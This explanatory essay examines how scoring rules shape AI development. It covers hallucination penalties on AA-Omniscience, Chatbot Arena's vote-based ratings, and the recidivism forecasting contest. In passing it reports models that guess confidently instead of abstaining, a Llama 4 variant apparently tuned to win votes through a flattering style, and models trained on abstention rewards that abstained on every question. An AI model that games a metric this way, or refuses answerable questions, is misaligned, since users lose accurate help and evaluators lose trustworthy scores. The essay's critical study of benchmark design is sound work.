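| Always abstaining | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6 | −50 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | −10 | −109 |

At the launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score because it made fewer errors. Claude 4.5 Haiku got less than half as many questions right as GPT-5 and still had a higher net score. Even a deduction of 1 per error changes the ranking a good deal.

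But it does not always favor the more cautious model. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro came first soon after the launch, mainly because of its accuracy. When Gemini did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88 percent of the time.

The penalty for wrong answers also affects the score less as models become more accurate. A model with 39 percent accuracy can lose up to 61 points, while one with 79 percent can lose only 21. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision without the questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79 percent) and net score (67). Those figures imply a hallucination rate of about 57 percent, far above the lowest rate, Gemini 4 Carbon's 4 percent.

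### What models and developers did in 2026

Most of the 2026 studies find that models respond weakly or inconsistently to a stated penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposed rule on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, they abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91 percent. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but instead reduced it by less than a percentage point, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the penalty for an error.

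One possible explanation is that the models don't know how likely they are to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model a reason to abstain when it should, but not the knowledge of when that is. Moon tested this explanation by showing the models an answer, telling them the probability that it was correct and asking whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Not knowing their chances therefore can't be the whole problem, at least for models of this size.

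Larger models do somewhat better. The four in the Nature study abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. Moon's review of related work includes *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), where abstention barely changed as the stated penalty grew, and *I-CALM* (2026), where rewarding abstention had far more effect than penalizing errors.

Evidence about developers is less direct. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score that deducts a point for each error, and Artificial Analysis now counts hallucination in its general ranking of models. The lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience have also fallen a lot. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26 percent, but answered only 16 percent of questions correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this was the lowest rate among models that answered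 at least 45 percent correctly. A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 percent. The new version of the test has different questions, but that can hardly explain so large a drop.

Other developers moved more slowly. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 57 percent, according to Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate was 86 percent, according to the website Live in the Future, even though three of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper had worked at OpenAI. Binary grading remains common. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) names four benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, including the MMLU exam and the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, none of which rewards abstaining.

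The general ranking also shows how easily a composite score can penalize a correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10 percent and the complement of the hallucination rate 5 percent. An earlier version gave each 6.25 percent, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 questions in 100 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 9 without a full answer. If the index uses the percentages as they stand, this earns 10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04 points. If the model answered one of those 9 correctly, it would earn 10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00. The extra correct answer would slightly lower this score, because the same 12 errors would make up a larger share of the failures, but it would not lower the net score.

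### Objections to the argument and the repair

Developers can train models to abstain regardless of what leaderboards reward, and some did so before anyone changed the scoring. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that its o1 models declined to answer more often than its GPT-4o models. OpenAI also released GPT-5-thinking-mini, even though it abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions and lost some accuracy by doing so. These cases count against the claim that accuracy leaderboards force developers to build models that guess, but they are compatible with the milder claim that accuracy scoring makes abstention less attractive. The experiment with the safeguard supports the milder claim, but it does not show that any developer has rejected such a method to protect a score.

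Choosing the size of the penalty is harder, because it can decide which model wins. In the results from November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude 4.5 Haiku by about 19 points with a deduction of 1 for each wrong answer, but lost by about 17 with a deduction of 3. The ranking of the leaders in late 2026 also depends on the deduction. With a deduction of 9, Claude Fable 5.2 would fall from 67 to about −29, while Gemini 4 Carbon would have at least 24. These models were not told about the larger deductions, and might have abstained more if they had been.

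Kalai and colleagues concede that the right penalty depends on the use. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, but an invented weight limit for an elevator could kill someone. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the question states it, and that a good model should do well at every threshold. But people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so a test that states one may not predict ordinary behavior. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a company's documents. It deducts 4 points for an error, which corresponds to t = 0.8, without disclosing the penalty to the products, to measure how they behave as sold.

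There is also disagreement about which benchmarks should penalize wrong answers. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the post that launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis argues that a model should never make up facts, but that in programming an attempt that may fail is still useful. But Kalai and colleagues would add confidence targets to SWE-bench, a programming test. Whether a penalty is needed depends largely on whether anyone checks the result, since running a faulty program often reveals the fault, while an invented date looks the same as a correct one.

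Finally, a penalty can make models abstain too much. Always abstaining is a degenerate solution that would have placed fourth of the 36 models in the first AA-Omniscience ranking, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, but every model attempted at least 42 percent of the questions. The hallucination rate alone is easier to exploit. According to Artificial Analysis, the model with the lowest rate in June 2026, 1 percent, had only about a billion parameters. Moon's models abstained on 91 percent of questions, although they got between 35 and 61 percent right when they had to answer. Training can have the same result. Moon cites a study in which models that earned points for abstaining ended up abstaining every time. Requiring a minimum accuracy would rule out the extreme cases, but in EvalRS a minimum hit rate led entrants to settle just above it.

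### Telling the effect of leaderboards from that of training

A developer can use right-or-wrong grades to choose the version of a model with the highest accuracy, or as the reward during training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* separates these roles and points out that reinforcement learning on GSM8K gives no reward to a response without the correct number. A model trained this way would learn to guess even if nobody published a leaderboard.

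The effect of the reward is easier to measure. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same questions, penalizing errors in only one, and then compare how often each abstains on new questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes training of this kind. Moon reports that models each trained for a single penalty did well at high penalties, while one model trained to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated responded only weakly. So training can change how often a model abstains, but this does not explain why developers choose one reward over another.

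The most direct evidence of leaderboards' effect would be internal records of model versions that developers rejected for lower accuracy even though they hallucinated less. Changes to a prominent ranking could also provide evidence. When Artificial Analysis added the hallucination rate to its general index, developers who advertise their place in that index gained a reason to reduce hallucinations, while other developers did not. If abstention then rose mainly in the advertisers' models, the ranking would be a likely cause, but if it rose equally in other developers' models, better training methods would be more likely. The comparison should use questions and instructions unlike the benchmark's own, because Moon's results show how much difference one line about abstaining can make.

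The available evidence suggests that training is at least part of the cause. Moon compared successive stages of the same models and found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9 percentage points during preference optimization, a stage in which a model learns from choices between pairs of answers. Such preferences, like user votes, can favor a confident style even when no accuracy score is involved. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of its original questions, and across 86 models the net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. Developers therefore do not seem to have trained on the published answers, though they may have trained their models to abstain on questions of that type.

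## Chatbot Arena: ranking by user votes

Right-or-wrong grading needs questions with a known answer, but people also ask language models for advice, stories and explanations, where many different replies can be good. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, has its users judge the replies. A user types any request, two anonymous models reply, and the user votes for the better reply or declares a tie. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. By June 2026 its users had cast more than 82 million votes, according to Arena.

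The ranking soon mattered well beyond universities. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were using Arena scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

### From votes to ratings

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favor those that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rate players in sports and online games. It gives every language model a strength, π, and assumes that

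P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The site then converts them to a scale familiar from chess, on which the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

R is a model's rating, the site's headline metric. If A leads B by 100 points, A's chance of winning a vote is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1/1.562, or 64 percent. With a 10-point lead, it is only 51.4 percent.

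The formula can compare two models that were never matched against each other. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76 percent of the time. This assumes that strength is a single quantity and that voters keep asking for the same kinds of things. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that requests in languages other than English rose from 24 percent in April 2023 to 44 percent in January 2025. A model that the site retired early received no votes on the newer mix of requests.

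Singh and colleagues simulated a ranking of four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, with the second kind gradually replacing the first. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order, including the places of models that stayed. A model's rating can therefore depend on which rivals take part, as its place in a Borda count can. Singh and colleagues chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on the real site.

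### What wins votes besides correctness

In August 2024 the ranking puzzled some of the site's users. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, shared sixth place, while Anthropic's larger Claude 3 Opus shared 16th. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, attributes part of the difference to the length and formatting of the models' replies. LMSYS estimated these effects and removed them from the ratings, a procedure it calls style control.

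Style control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)).

Here β is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, z is the length of A's reply minus the length of B's, divided by their combined length, and γ is the effect of z on the vote. Twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore matter a lot when the replies have 20 and 40 tokens, and hardly at all when they have 500 and 520. Similar terms account for headers, lists and bold text.

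The program can separate γ from the strengths because each model's replies vary in length. If a model beats a given rival more often when its reply is the longer one, the program attributes the difference to length. The style-controlled ranking uses β alone.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS rescaled the features to make them comparable. If it used the standard deviation as the unit, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56 percent of votes between equally strong models, which is equivalent to a lead of 43 rating points. Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one in 64 percent of votes, a lead of 100 points, and its replies are typically one standard deviation longer. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length and leaves a lead of 57, which corresponds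 to winning 58 percent of votes.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The leader kept its place, but Grok-2-mini fell twelve places and Claude 3 Opus rose six. The effects of length and formatting on these shifts are hard to separate. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, to 0.111, presumably because long replies also tend to contain more lists.

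A longer reply may also deserve its votes. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where writing out the steps makes a reply both longer and more likely to be right. Style control would then take away credit the model had earned. The adjusted rating is best read as an estimate of how a model would do if both replies had the same length and layout, which is useful but isn't the same as the model's quality.

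Friendly replies also tend to win votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 post on the site's blog, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to sort replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, equivalent to a lead of almost 100 rating points. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked for insults ("Roast me"). These are raw win rates, so they may partly reflect cheerful replies being longer or coming from stronger models. When the regression included tone and emojis along with length and formatting, length still had by far the largest coefficient, positive tone had a small effect, and emojis had almost none.

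Each version of style control adjusts only for the features it measures. The 2024 version did not measure tone, so a developer could have made a model more cheerful and kept any extra votes it won as a result.

### The Llama 4 variant

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was one of the models that dropped in the ranking that also controlled for tone. It had entered the ordinary ranking in second place that month, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

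Meta had labeled the model as experimental, but many users assumed it was the same Llama 4 Maverick that Meta was releasing to the public. When they tried the public version, they noticed that it lacked the leaderboard model's expressive, emoji-filled style. The site's operators said that Meta's variant appeared to be optimized for human approval. They tightened their rules and published more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons, in which it consistently gave longer and more engaging answers than the public version.

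Meta had partly disclosed the difference in the label, and the votes were real. But someone choosing a model from the leaderboard would have got a different one, whose rating could have been much lower. Most benchmarks rest on the assumption that people will get the system that earned the high score, and until this episode Chatbot Arena had not made sure that they would.

### Private tests and the luckiest variant

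Meta had also been testing many other versions. Singh and colleagues collected random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Another 16 from Meta appeared on the site's image leaderboard. Developers saw the scores of their private variants and could choose to publish only the best. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

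Many of the people who wrote the paper work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They acknowledge this and say the study grew out of their experience entering those models.

Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates quality even when the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten variants that all have a true rating of 1,200, and the site measures each with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true rating, or about 1,215. The same selection effect inflates scores when a translation system uses an automatic metric to pick among many candidate translations.

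| Equally good variants tested | Average apparent advantage of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

An error of 10 points in a model's rating is realistic. If a model wins half of 1,000 votes, the minimum the site now accepts, the standard error of its win rate is 1.6 percentage points. Near an even score, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating's standard error is about 11 points.

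Singh and colleagues also tested this on the site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. One was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered good candidates for release, were rated 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than the expected statistical error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the better of two scores benefits from that error.

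The operators have a stronger case on the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain from ten variants at about 100 points in one place, and the gain from twenty at about 50 in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena points out that they depend on how much the variants' scores are assumed to differ. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. For luck alone, the calculation above gives about 14 points in that case, which is much closer to LMArena's figure than to the paper's.

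The operators also say that the bias fades as the site collects new votes. If luck adds 17 points to a variant's score after 1,000 votes, pooling those votes with 2,000 new ones reduces the expected bias to about 6 points. In response to the paper, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

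New votes do not remove real advantages. A developer with 27 variants can find the one whose length and tone voters like best, and that one will keep winning votes until their tastes change. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because "a good benchmark should help people find the best model." The benefit depends on how well votes on the site reflect what people need elsewhere. A visitor who sees two replies for a minute may prefer the more confident one without knowing that it contains an error.

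### Who gets the data and what it is worth

Every comparison also sends a user's request to two developers, or to the companies running their models. A developer that runs its own model sees every request sent to it. If another company hosted the model, the developer could get only 20 percent of that data, and had to ask for it.

| Share of the site's data, as estimated by Singh and colleagues | |
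|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All other proprietary models | 21.8% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9 percent, not the 8.8 percent it understood the paper to claim. The two sides largely agree on the numbers, since the paper's low figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding those with downloadable weights gives 38.6 percent. They disagree about whether the distribution is fair. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34 percent of comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3 percent. LMArena says it shows the best models more often so that visitors get better replies. That is a sensible way to run a popular website, but it also gives the leading developers the most data to help them stay ahead.

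The data are valuable partly because users repeat one another. Of the requests that Cohere received through the site in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training data that came from the site. They compared each copy's replies with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

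| Training data from the site | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins rose by 112 percent in relative terms, while MMLU scores fell slightly. The training therefore made the model better at the kind of conversation people have on the site without making it more knowledgeable. The gain still had some value, since many people want help with such requests.

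LMArena objects that a language model, GPT-4o, judged these replies, so the experiment doesn't show how people would vote. In October 2026 the company's own researchers supplied evidence about human votes, though for images rather than text. They trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on 5 million votes from the site, combined with grades based on written criteria. Arena reports that the model reached second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard, where people vote. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the votes rather than the written criteria, but a developer with enough of this data can evidently raise a model's rank substantially.

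### Rules and revenue in 2026

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes to the site. The Arena rules in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, clearly include one of them.

| Recommendation | Rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
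| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Arena may retire a model that has a newer version or cheaper, better rivals |
| Show models whose ratings are most uncertain more often | Chances are typically equal, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |

Other rules address the problem that the Llama 4 episode exposed. The leaderboard lists only models that are publicly available or will be within two weeks. If a model is not yet available, its developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. The model must also stay available for at least 30 days. A model that Arena tested privately before its release keeps a preliminary score until it has enough fresh votes.

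These rules make it more likely that a rating belongs to a model people can use, and they limit the role of luck. Developers can still test as many variants as the system can handle and release the one voters like best.

Arena now also has a financial interest in testing. Its paid evaluation service had annualized revenue of $100 million in June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January. The research firm Sacra explains that customers pay according to how many comparisons, votes and requests they use, so revenue grows when labs test more. A strict limit on testing could therefore reduce Arena's revenue. This conflict of interest doesn't prove bias, and Arena has published its ranking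 code and part of its data so that outsiders can check the ratings, though they can't check private scores, which Arena doesn't publish.

Developers value a high rank on Arena. In August 2026, Microsoft AI announced a new image generator under the title *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). The second sentence of the announcement gives the gain over the previous version as 79 points, which means winning about 61 percent of direct comparisons between the two. Microsoft does not say there whether it trained on votes, but a company that advertises its rank has a reason to try to raise it.

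In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with the factual accuracy of replies, to account for errors that voters may miss. Arena measured accuracy using more than 2 million claims that it had labeled as true or false, and gave it a nominal weight of 25 percent. It expects this to keep both inaccurate models and models that are never wrong but rarely helpful out of first place. This could offset some of the advantage of confident wrong answers. However, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, visitors had to select the new ranking from a menu of filters. As long as the ordinary ranking appears first, developers who want to advertise their place have more reason to pursue votes than accuracy.

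The company also began publishing automatic scores for new models while waiting for votes. Two months later it reported that language models used as judges prefer their own replies 70 percent more often than people do, so such scores need careful correction.

### Researchers who use rankings they distrust

Leaderboards steer development partly through the people who use them to choose models. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, most of them doctoral students, about how they pick language models for their research. All eight doubted the rankings. Seven said companies can tune their models to fixed benchmarks, and five mentioned that people could manipulate the votes on sites like Arena. They still used rankings as "weak priors", rough first guesses that narrow down the options. One described a cycle of excitement and disappointment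 with each new model.

Seven of the eight relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations rather than leaderboards, and seven also tried models on their own tasks. If this is typical, a misleading rank does limited harm to an individual researcher, who will soon notice that the model disappoints. But the rank can still determine which models researchers try, and the colleagues who recommend models may have looked at the leaderboard themselves.

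The pressure to follow rankings depended on the field. All three researchers in natural language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with the highest-ranked models. Reviewers had asked one participant why a paper did not use a larger model, although the university could not afford to run one. The researchers in human-computer interaction and those in computer systems and privacy reported no such pressure.

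All eight preferred rankings based on votes to fixed tests, mainly because the requests come from real users and the results are easier to understand. Several also wanted information that a single rating leaves out. Seven asked what each model costs to use, five asked for separate results by type of task, and four asked who the voters were. Arena added costs and task categories to its leaderboard for AI agents in August 2026.

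The study is too small to establish how common these attitudes are, and it relied on participants' own descriptions of their habits. Five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and the interviewers showed them examples. Their preference for votes may be a first impression, and they are unlikely to have been using rankings to choose models. The claim that people use rankings they distrust is most convincing for the three language researchers, whose reviewers expected them to keep up with the top models.

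## The US recidivism forecasting challenge: a fairness penalty in the score

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, ran a contest to forecast new arrests among people on parole in Georgia. Parole departments use such forecasts to decide how closely to supervise each person. Existing tools tend to overstate the risk for people of color, so the agency offered separate prizes for forecasts that were both accurate and fair. Its fairness score had the same flaw as EvalRS's, which rates a recommender that always misses as perfectly fair. Entrants could remove the measured racial gap by predicting that nobody would be arrested again, and at least two of the winning teams did.

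### The data and the prizes

The National Institute of Justice's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* defines recidivism as an arrest for a new felony or misdemeanor. The data covered more than 25,000 people who left Georgia prisons on parole between 2013 and 2015, with details such as age, race, criminal history, jobs and drug tests. Entrants received the outcomes for 70 percent of these people, and the agency held out the other 7,807 as the test set. The challenge had three rounds, one for each year after release. In each round, entrants submitted a probability of arrest for everyone in the test set who had not been arrested in an earlier year.

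The prizes totaled $723,000, of which $648,000 was for accuracy alone. The other $75,000 funded six fairness prizes of $12,500, one for forecasts about men and one for forecasts about women in each round. A team could submit only one set of forecasts per round, so it had to compete for both accuracy and fairness prizes with the same forecasts.

### The Brier score

The agency measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities:

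Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)².

The outcome is 1 for a person with a new arrest and 0 for anyone else. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 for everyone scores 0.25. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022), the agency's own analysis, reports that using the average arrest rate as the forecast for every man scored 0.215 in the first round. The most accurate entry scored 0.190.

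The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If a person's true risk is p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = p × (1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when the forecast equals the true risk. But a small departure from the true risk adds very little error. Reporting 0.5 for somebody with a risk of 0.6 adds only 0.01 to that person's error.

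### The fairness penalty

To measure fairness, the agency turned the probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. A forecast of 0.5 or more flagged a person as likely to reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the forecasts flag. If 1,000 Black men have no new arrest and the forecasts flag 50 of them, the rate for Black men is 5 percent. The formula, which the agency applied separately to men and women, was

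fairness score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − gap),

where the gap is the difference between the false positive rates for Black and white people, ignoring its sign. Higher scores are better.

The agency had a good reason to focus on false positives. White and colleagues explain that a mistaken high-risk label can lead to excessive supervision, which research links to worse outcomes, and that it uses up resources other people need. The agency did not regard the formula as definitive. In the National Institute of Justice's *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Webinar Transcript* (2021), Joel Hunt, a computer scientist at the agency, says that focusing on false negatives "would've been just as correct" and that winners would have a chance to suggest other measures.

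Because the two parts are multiplied, even a small gap lowers the score considerably. With a Brier score of 0.19 and a gap of three percentage points, the fairness score is 0.81 × 0.97, or 0.786. Giving every man the average arrest rate would have scored 0.785 in the first round, with no gap because nobody would have reached 0.5. A three-point gap therefore cancels almost all the benefit of the most accurate model in the contest.

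### Keeping every forecast below 0.5

If no forecast reaches 0.5, neither group has any false positives and the gap is zero. An entrant can ensure this by lowering every forecast of 0.5 or higher to just below 0.5.

Suppose 5 percent of people have a true risk of 0.6 and the entrant forecasts 0.49 for them. This adds (0.6 − 0.49)² = 0.0121 to the expected error for each of them, but only 0.05 × 0.0121 = 0.0006 to the average over everyone.

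| | Honest forecasts | Forecasts capped at 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1900 | 0.1906 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.03 | 0 |
| Fairness score | 0.786 | 0.809 |

Closing the gap raises the score about 40 times as much as the loss of accuracy lowers it. In this example, honest forecasts would score higher only if their gap were below a tenth of a percentage point.

Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, tested whether a more serious method could do better. They used the public part of the contest data, training their models on 9,000 people and testing them on about 9,000 others. They began with ordinary linear regression and tried several ways of making it fairer:

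- adding a penalty during training if Black and white people without a new arrest got different average forecasts
- having a general-purpose optimizer search for the model with the highest fairness score
- subtracting a constant from the forecasts of Black people above the cutoff, without going further than just below it
- capping all forecasts just below the cutoff

*NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA* (Porter and Mohler, 2022) gives results for the contest's cutoff and for a lower one. The false positive rates are for Black and white people, in that order.

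| Method | False positive rates, cutoff 0.5 | Score | False positive rates, cutoff 0.3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4.8%, 3.0% | 0.793 | 48.5%, 35.4% | 0.702 |
| Penalty during training | 4.3%, 2.6% | 0.794 | 47.8%, 37.7% | 0.725 |
| General-purpose optimizer | 3.5%, 2.1% | 0.796 | 43.4%, 42.8% | 0.795 |
| Lower forecasts for Black people | 3.4%, 3.0% | 0.804 | 36.9%, 35.4% | 0.795 |
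| Cap on all forecasts | 0%, 0% | 0.808 | 0%, 0% | 0.798 |

Capping matched or beat every other method. Mohler and Porter conclude that the formula encourages "trivial solutions that forecast no one will recidivate".

The 0.5 cutoff mattered so much because the base rate was low. Just under 30 percent of people had a new arrest in the first year, so few forecasts came near 0.5. Even ordinary models therefore made few false positives, and a team that just minimized its Brier score got close to the best fairness score. With a cutoff of 0.7, linear regression flagged nobody.

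The high cutoff also hid a large difference between the groups. The same linear regression has a gap of 1.8 percentage points at 0.5 and 13.1 points at 0.3. Porter and Mohler think a cutoff near 0.3 would have put more emphasis on fairness and might have led to more innovation. It would have made the gap harder to ignore, but even at 0.3, capping scores at least as high as anything else in their results. The loss from capping rises to about 0.01 at the lower cutoff, which is small compared with the 13-point gap.

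### How the capped entries placed

Porter and Mohler competed as PASDA and capped their forecasts for women in all three rounds. The National Institute of Justice's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Results* put them first, third and second for fairness among women. They left their forecasts for men uncapped in the first two rounds and missed the top five both times, although their gaps were only 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points. With no gap, their first-round forecasts for men would have scored about 0.808, enough for second or third place. In the third round they capped the forecasts for men too, but still finished 0.0003 behind fifth place.

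The other team was MCHawks. Circo and Wheeler (2022) write in *National Institute of Justice Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* that they biased their predictions "to never exceed .499". They had tried training a model to be fair, but on new data it did no better than capping. Their entries placed between second and fifth for fairness in the first two rounds. In the second round, the same capped forecasts also won two first prizes for accuracy among small teams.

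Wheeler believes that capping may have kept them from winning accuracy prizes in the first round (*Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*). With no gap, their fairness score is 1 minus their Brier score, so their Brier score for women must have been 0.1558, only 0.0003 worse than that of the last prize-winning entry. Wheeler would have preferred to submit separate forecasts for accuracy and fairness.

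Circo and Wheeler also had a statistical reason for capping. When a model flags only a few people, chance has a large effect on the gap. Their illustration overstates this effect because it divides false positives by the number of women flagged instead of the number without a new arrest. For the contest itself, the agency's figures imply that the third-round test data included 196 Black women without a new arrest, so flagging one of them by mistake would have raised the false positive rate for Black women by about half a percentage point.

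That could have decided the prize. The team TrueFit had the lowest Brier score for women in that round, 0.1139, but did not make the top five for the fairness prize. With no gap, it would have won with 0.8861. One wrongly flagged Black woman and no wrongly flagged white women would have lowered its score to 0.8816, just below the fifth-place score.

Teams could also win without capping. Three of the six first prizes went to entries with a small gap, whose better accuracy outweighed the penalty. Of the 30 top-five places, 15 went to entries without a penalty, 11 of them for forecasts about women. Some of these teams may not have capped anything, since risks above 0.5 were rare among women, and nearly half of all entries in the third round had no penalty for women. Capping also increases the error more for a model that can identify high-risk people with confidence. Lowering a correct forecast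 of 0.9 to 0.5 adds 0.16 to the expected error for that person, 16 times as much as lowering one of 0.6 to 0.5.

### The agency's interpretation

White and colleagues noticed in 2022 that simple models based on average arrest rates received no fairness penalty because they flagged nobody. They still took the winners' small penalties as a sign that these teams had predicted women's recidivism more fairly, though they added that women's lower arrest rates probably explained this. The National Institute of Justice went further in its public summary, writing that "as the accuracies of models improved, so did model fairness".

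The results do not support that conclusion. The agency chose the fairness winners by a score that included the penalty, so their penalties would have been smaller than average even if accuracy and fairness were unrelated. Some winners had no penalty only because they capped their forecasts.

White, Rief and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in a later report from the agency, *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*. They acknowledge that the contest defined accuracy and fairness narrowly, and they regret not asking winners to discuss why fairness matters. They think the differences in accuracy among the winners had no practical importance and that simple models did about as well as complex ones.

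Six winning papers criticized the 0.5 cutoff, according to *Challenge Accepted?* (Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), a critique by researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and its New York affiliate. Jegede and colleagues argue that the agency could have found the problem in time if it had let participants comment on the design. The agency asked winners to suggest alternatives, but only in the papers they wrote after the contest.

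### Arrests as a proxy for crime

Even with a better formula, the contest would have measured fairness in predicting arrests rather than crimes. Jegede and colleagues argue that arrests are a biased proxy for crime because they depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. Black people make up about 33 percent of Georgia's population and 64 percent of arrests. If police watch one group more closely, two people equally likely to commit a crime can have different chances of arrest. A model can then be fair in predicting arrests but unfair in predicting crimes.

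The data also included the supervision level that the parole department had assigned using an earlier risk tool. Closer supervision can uncover more offenses, so a high-risk forecast may help cause the arrest it predicts.

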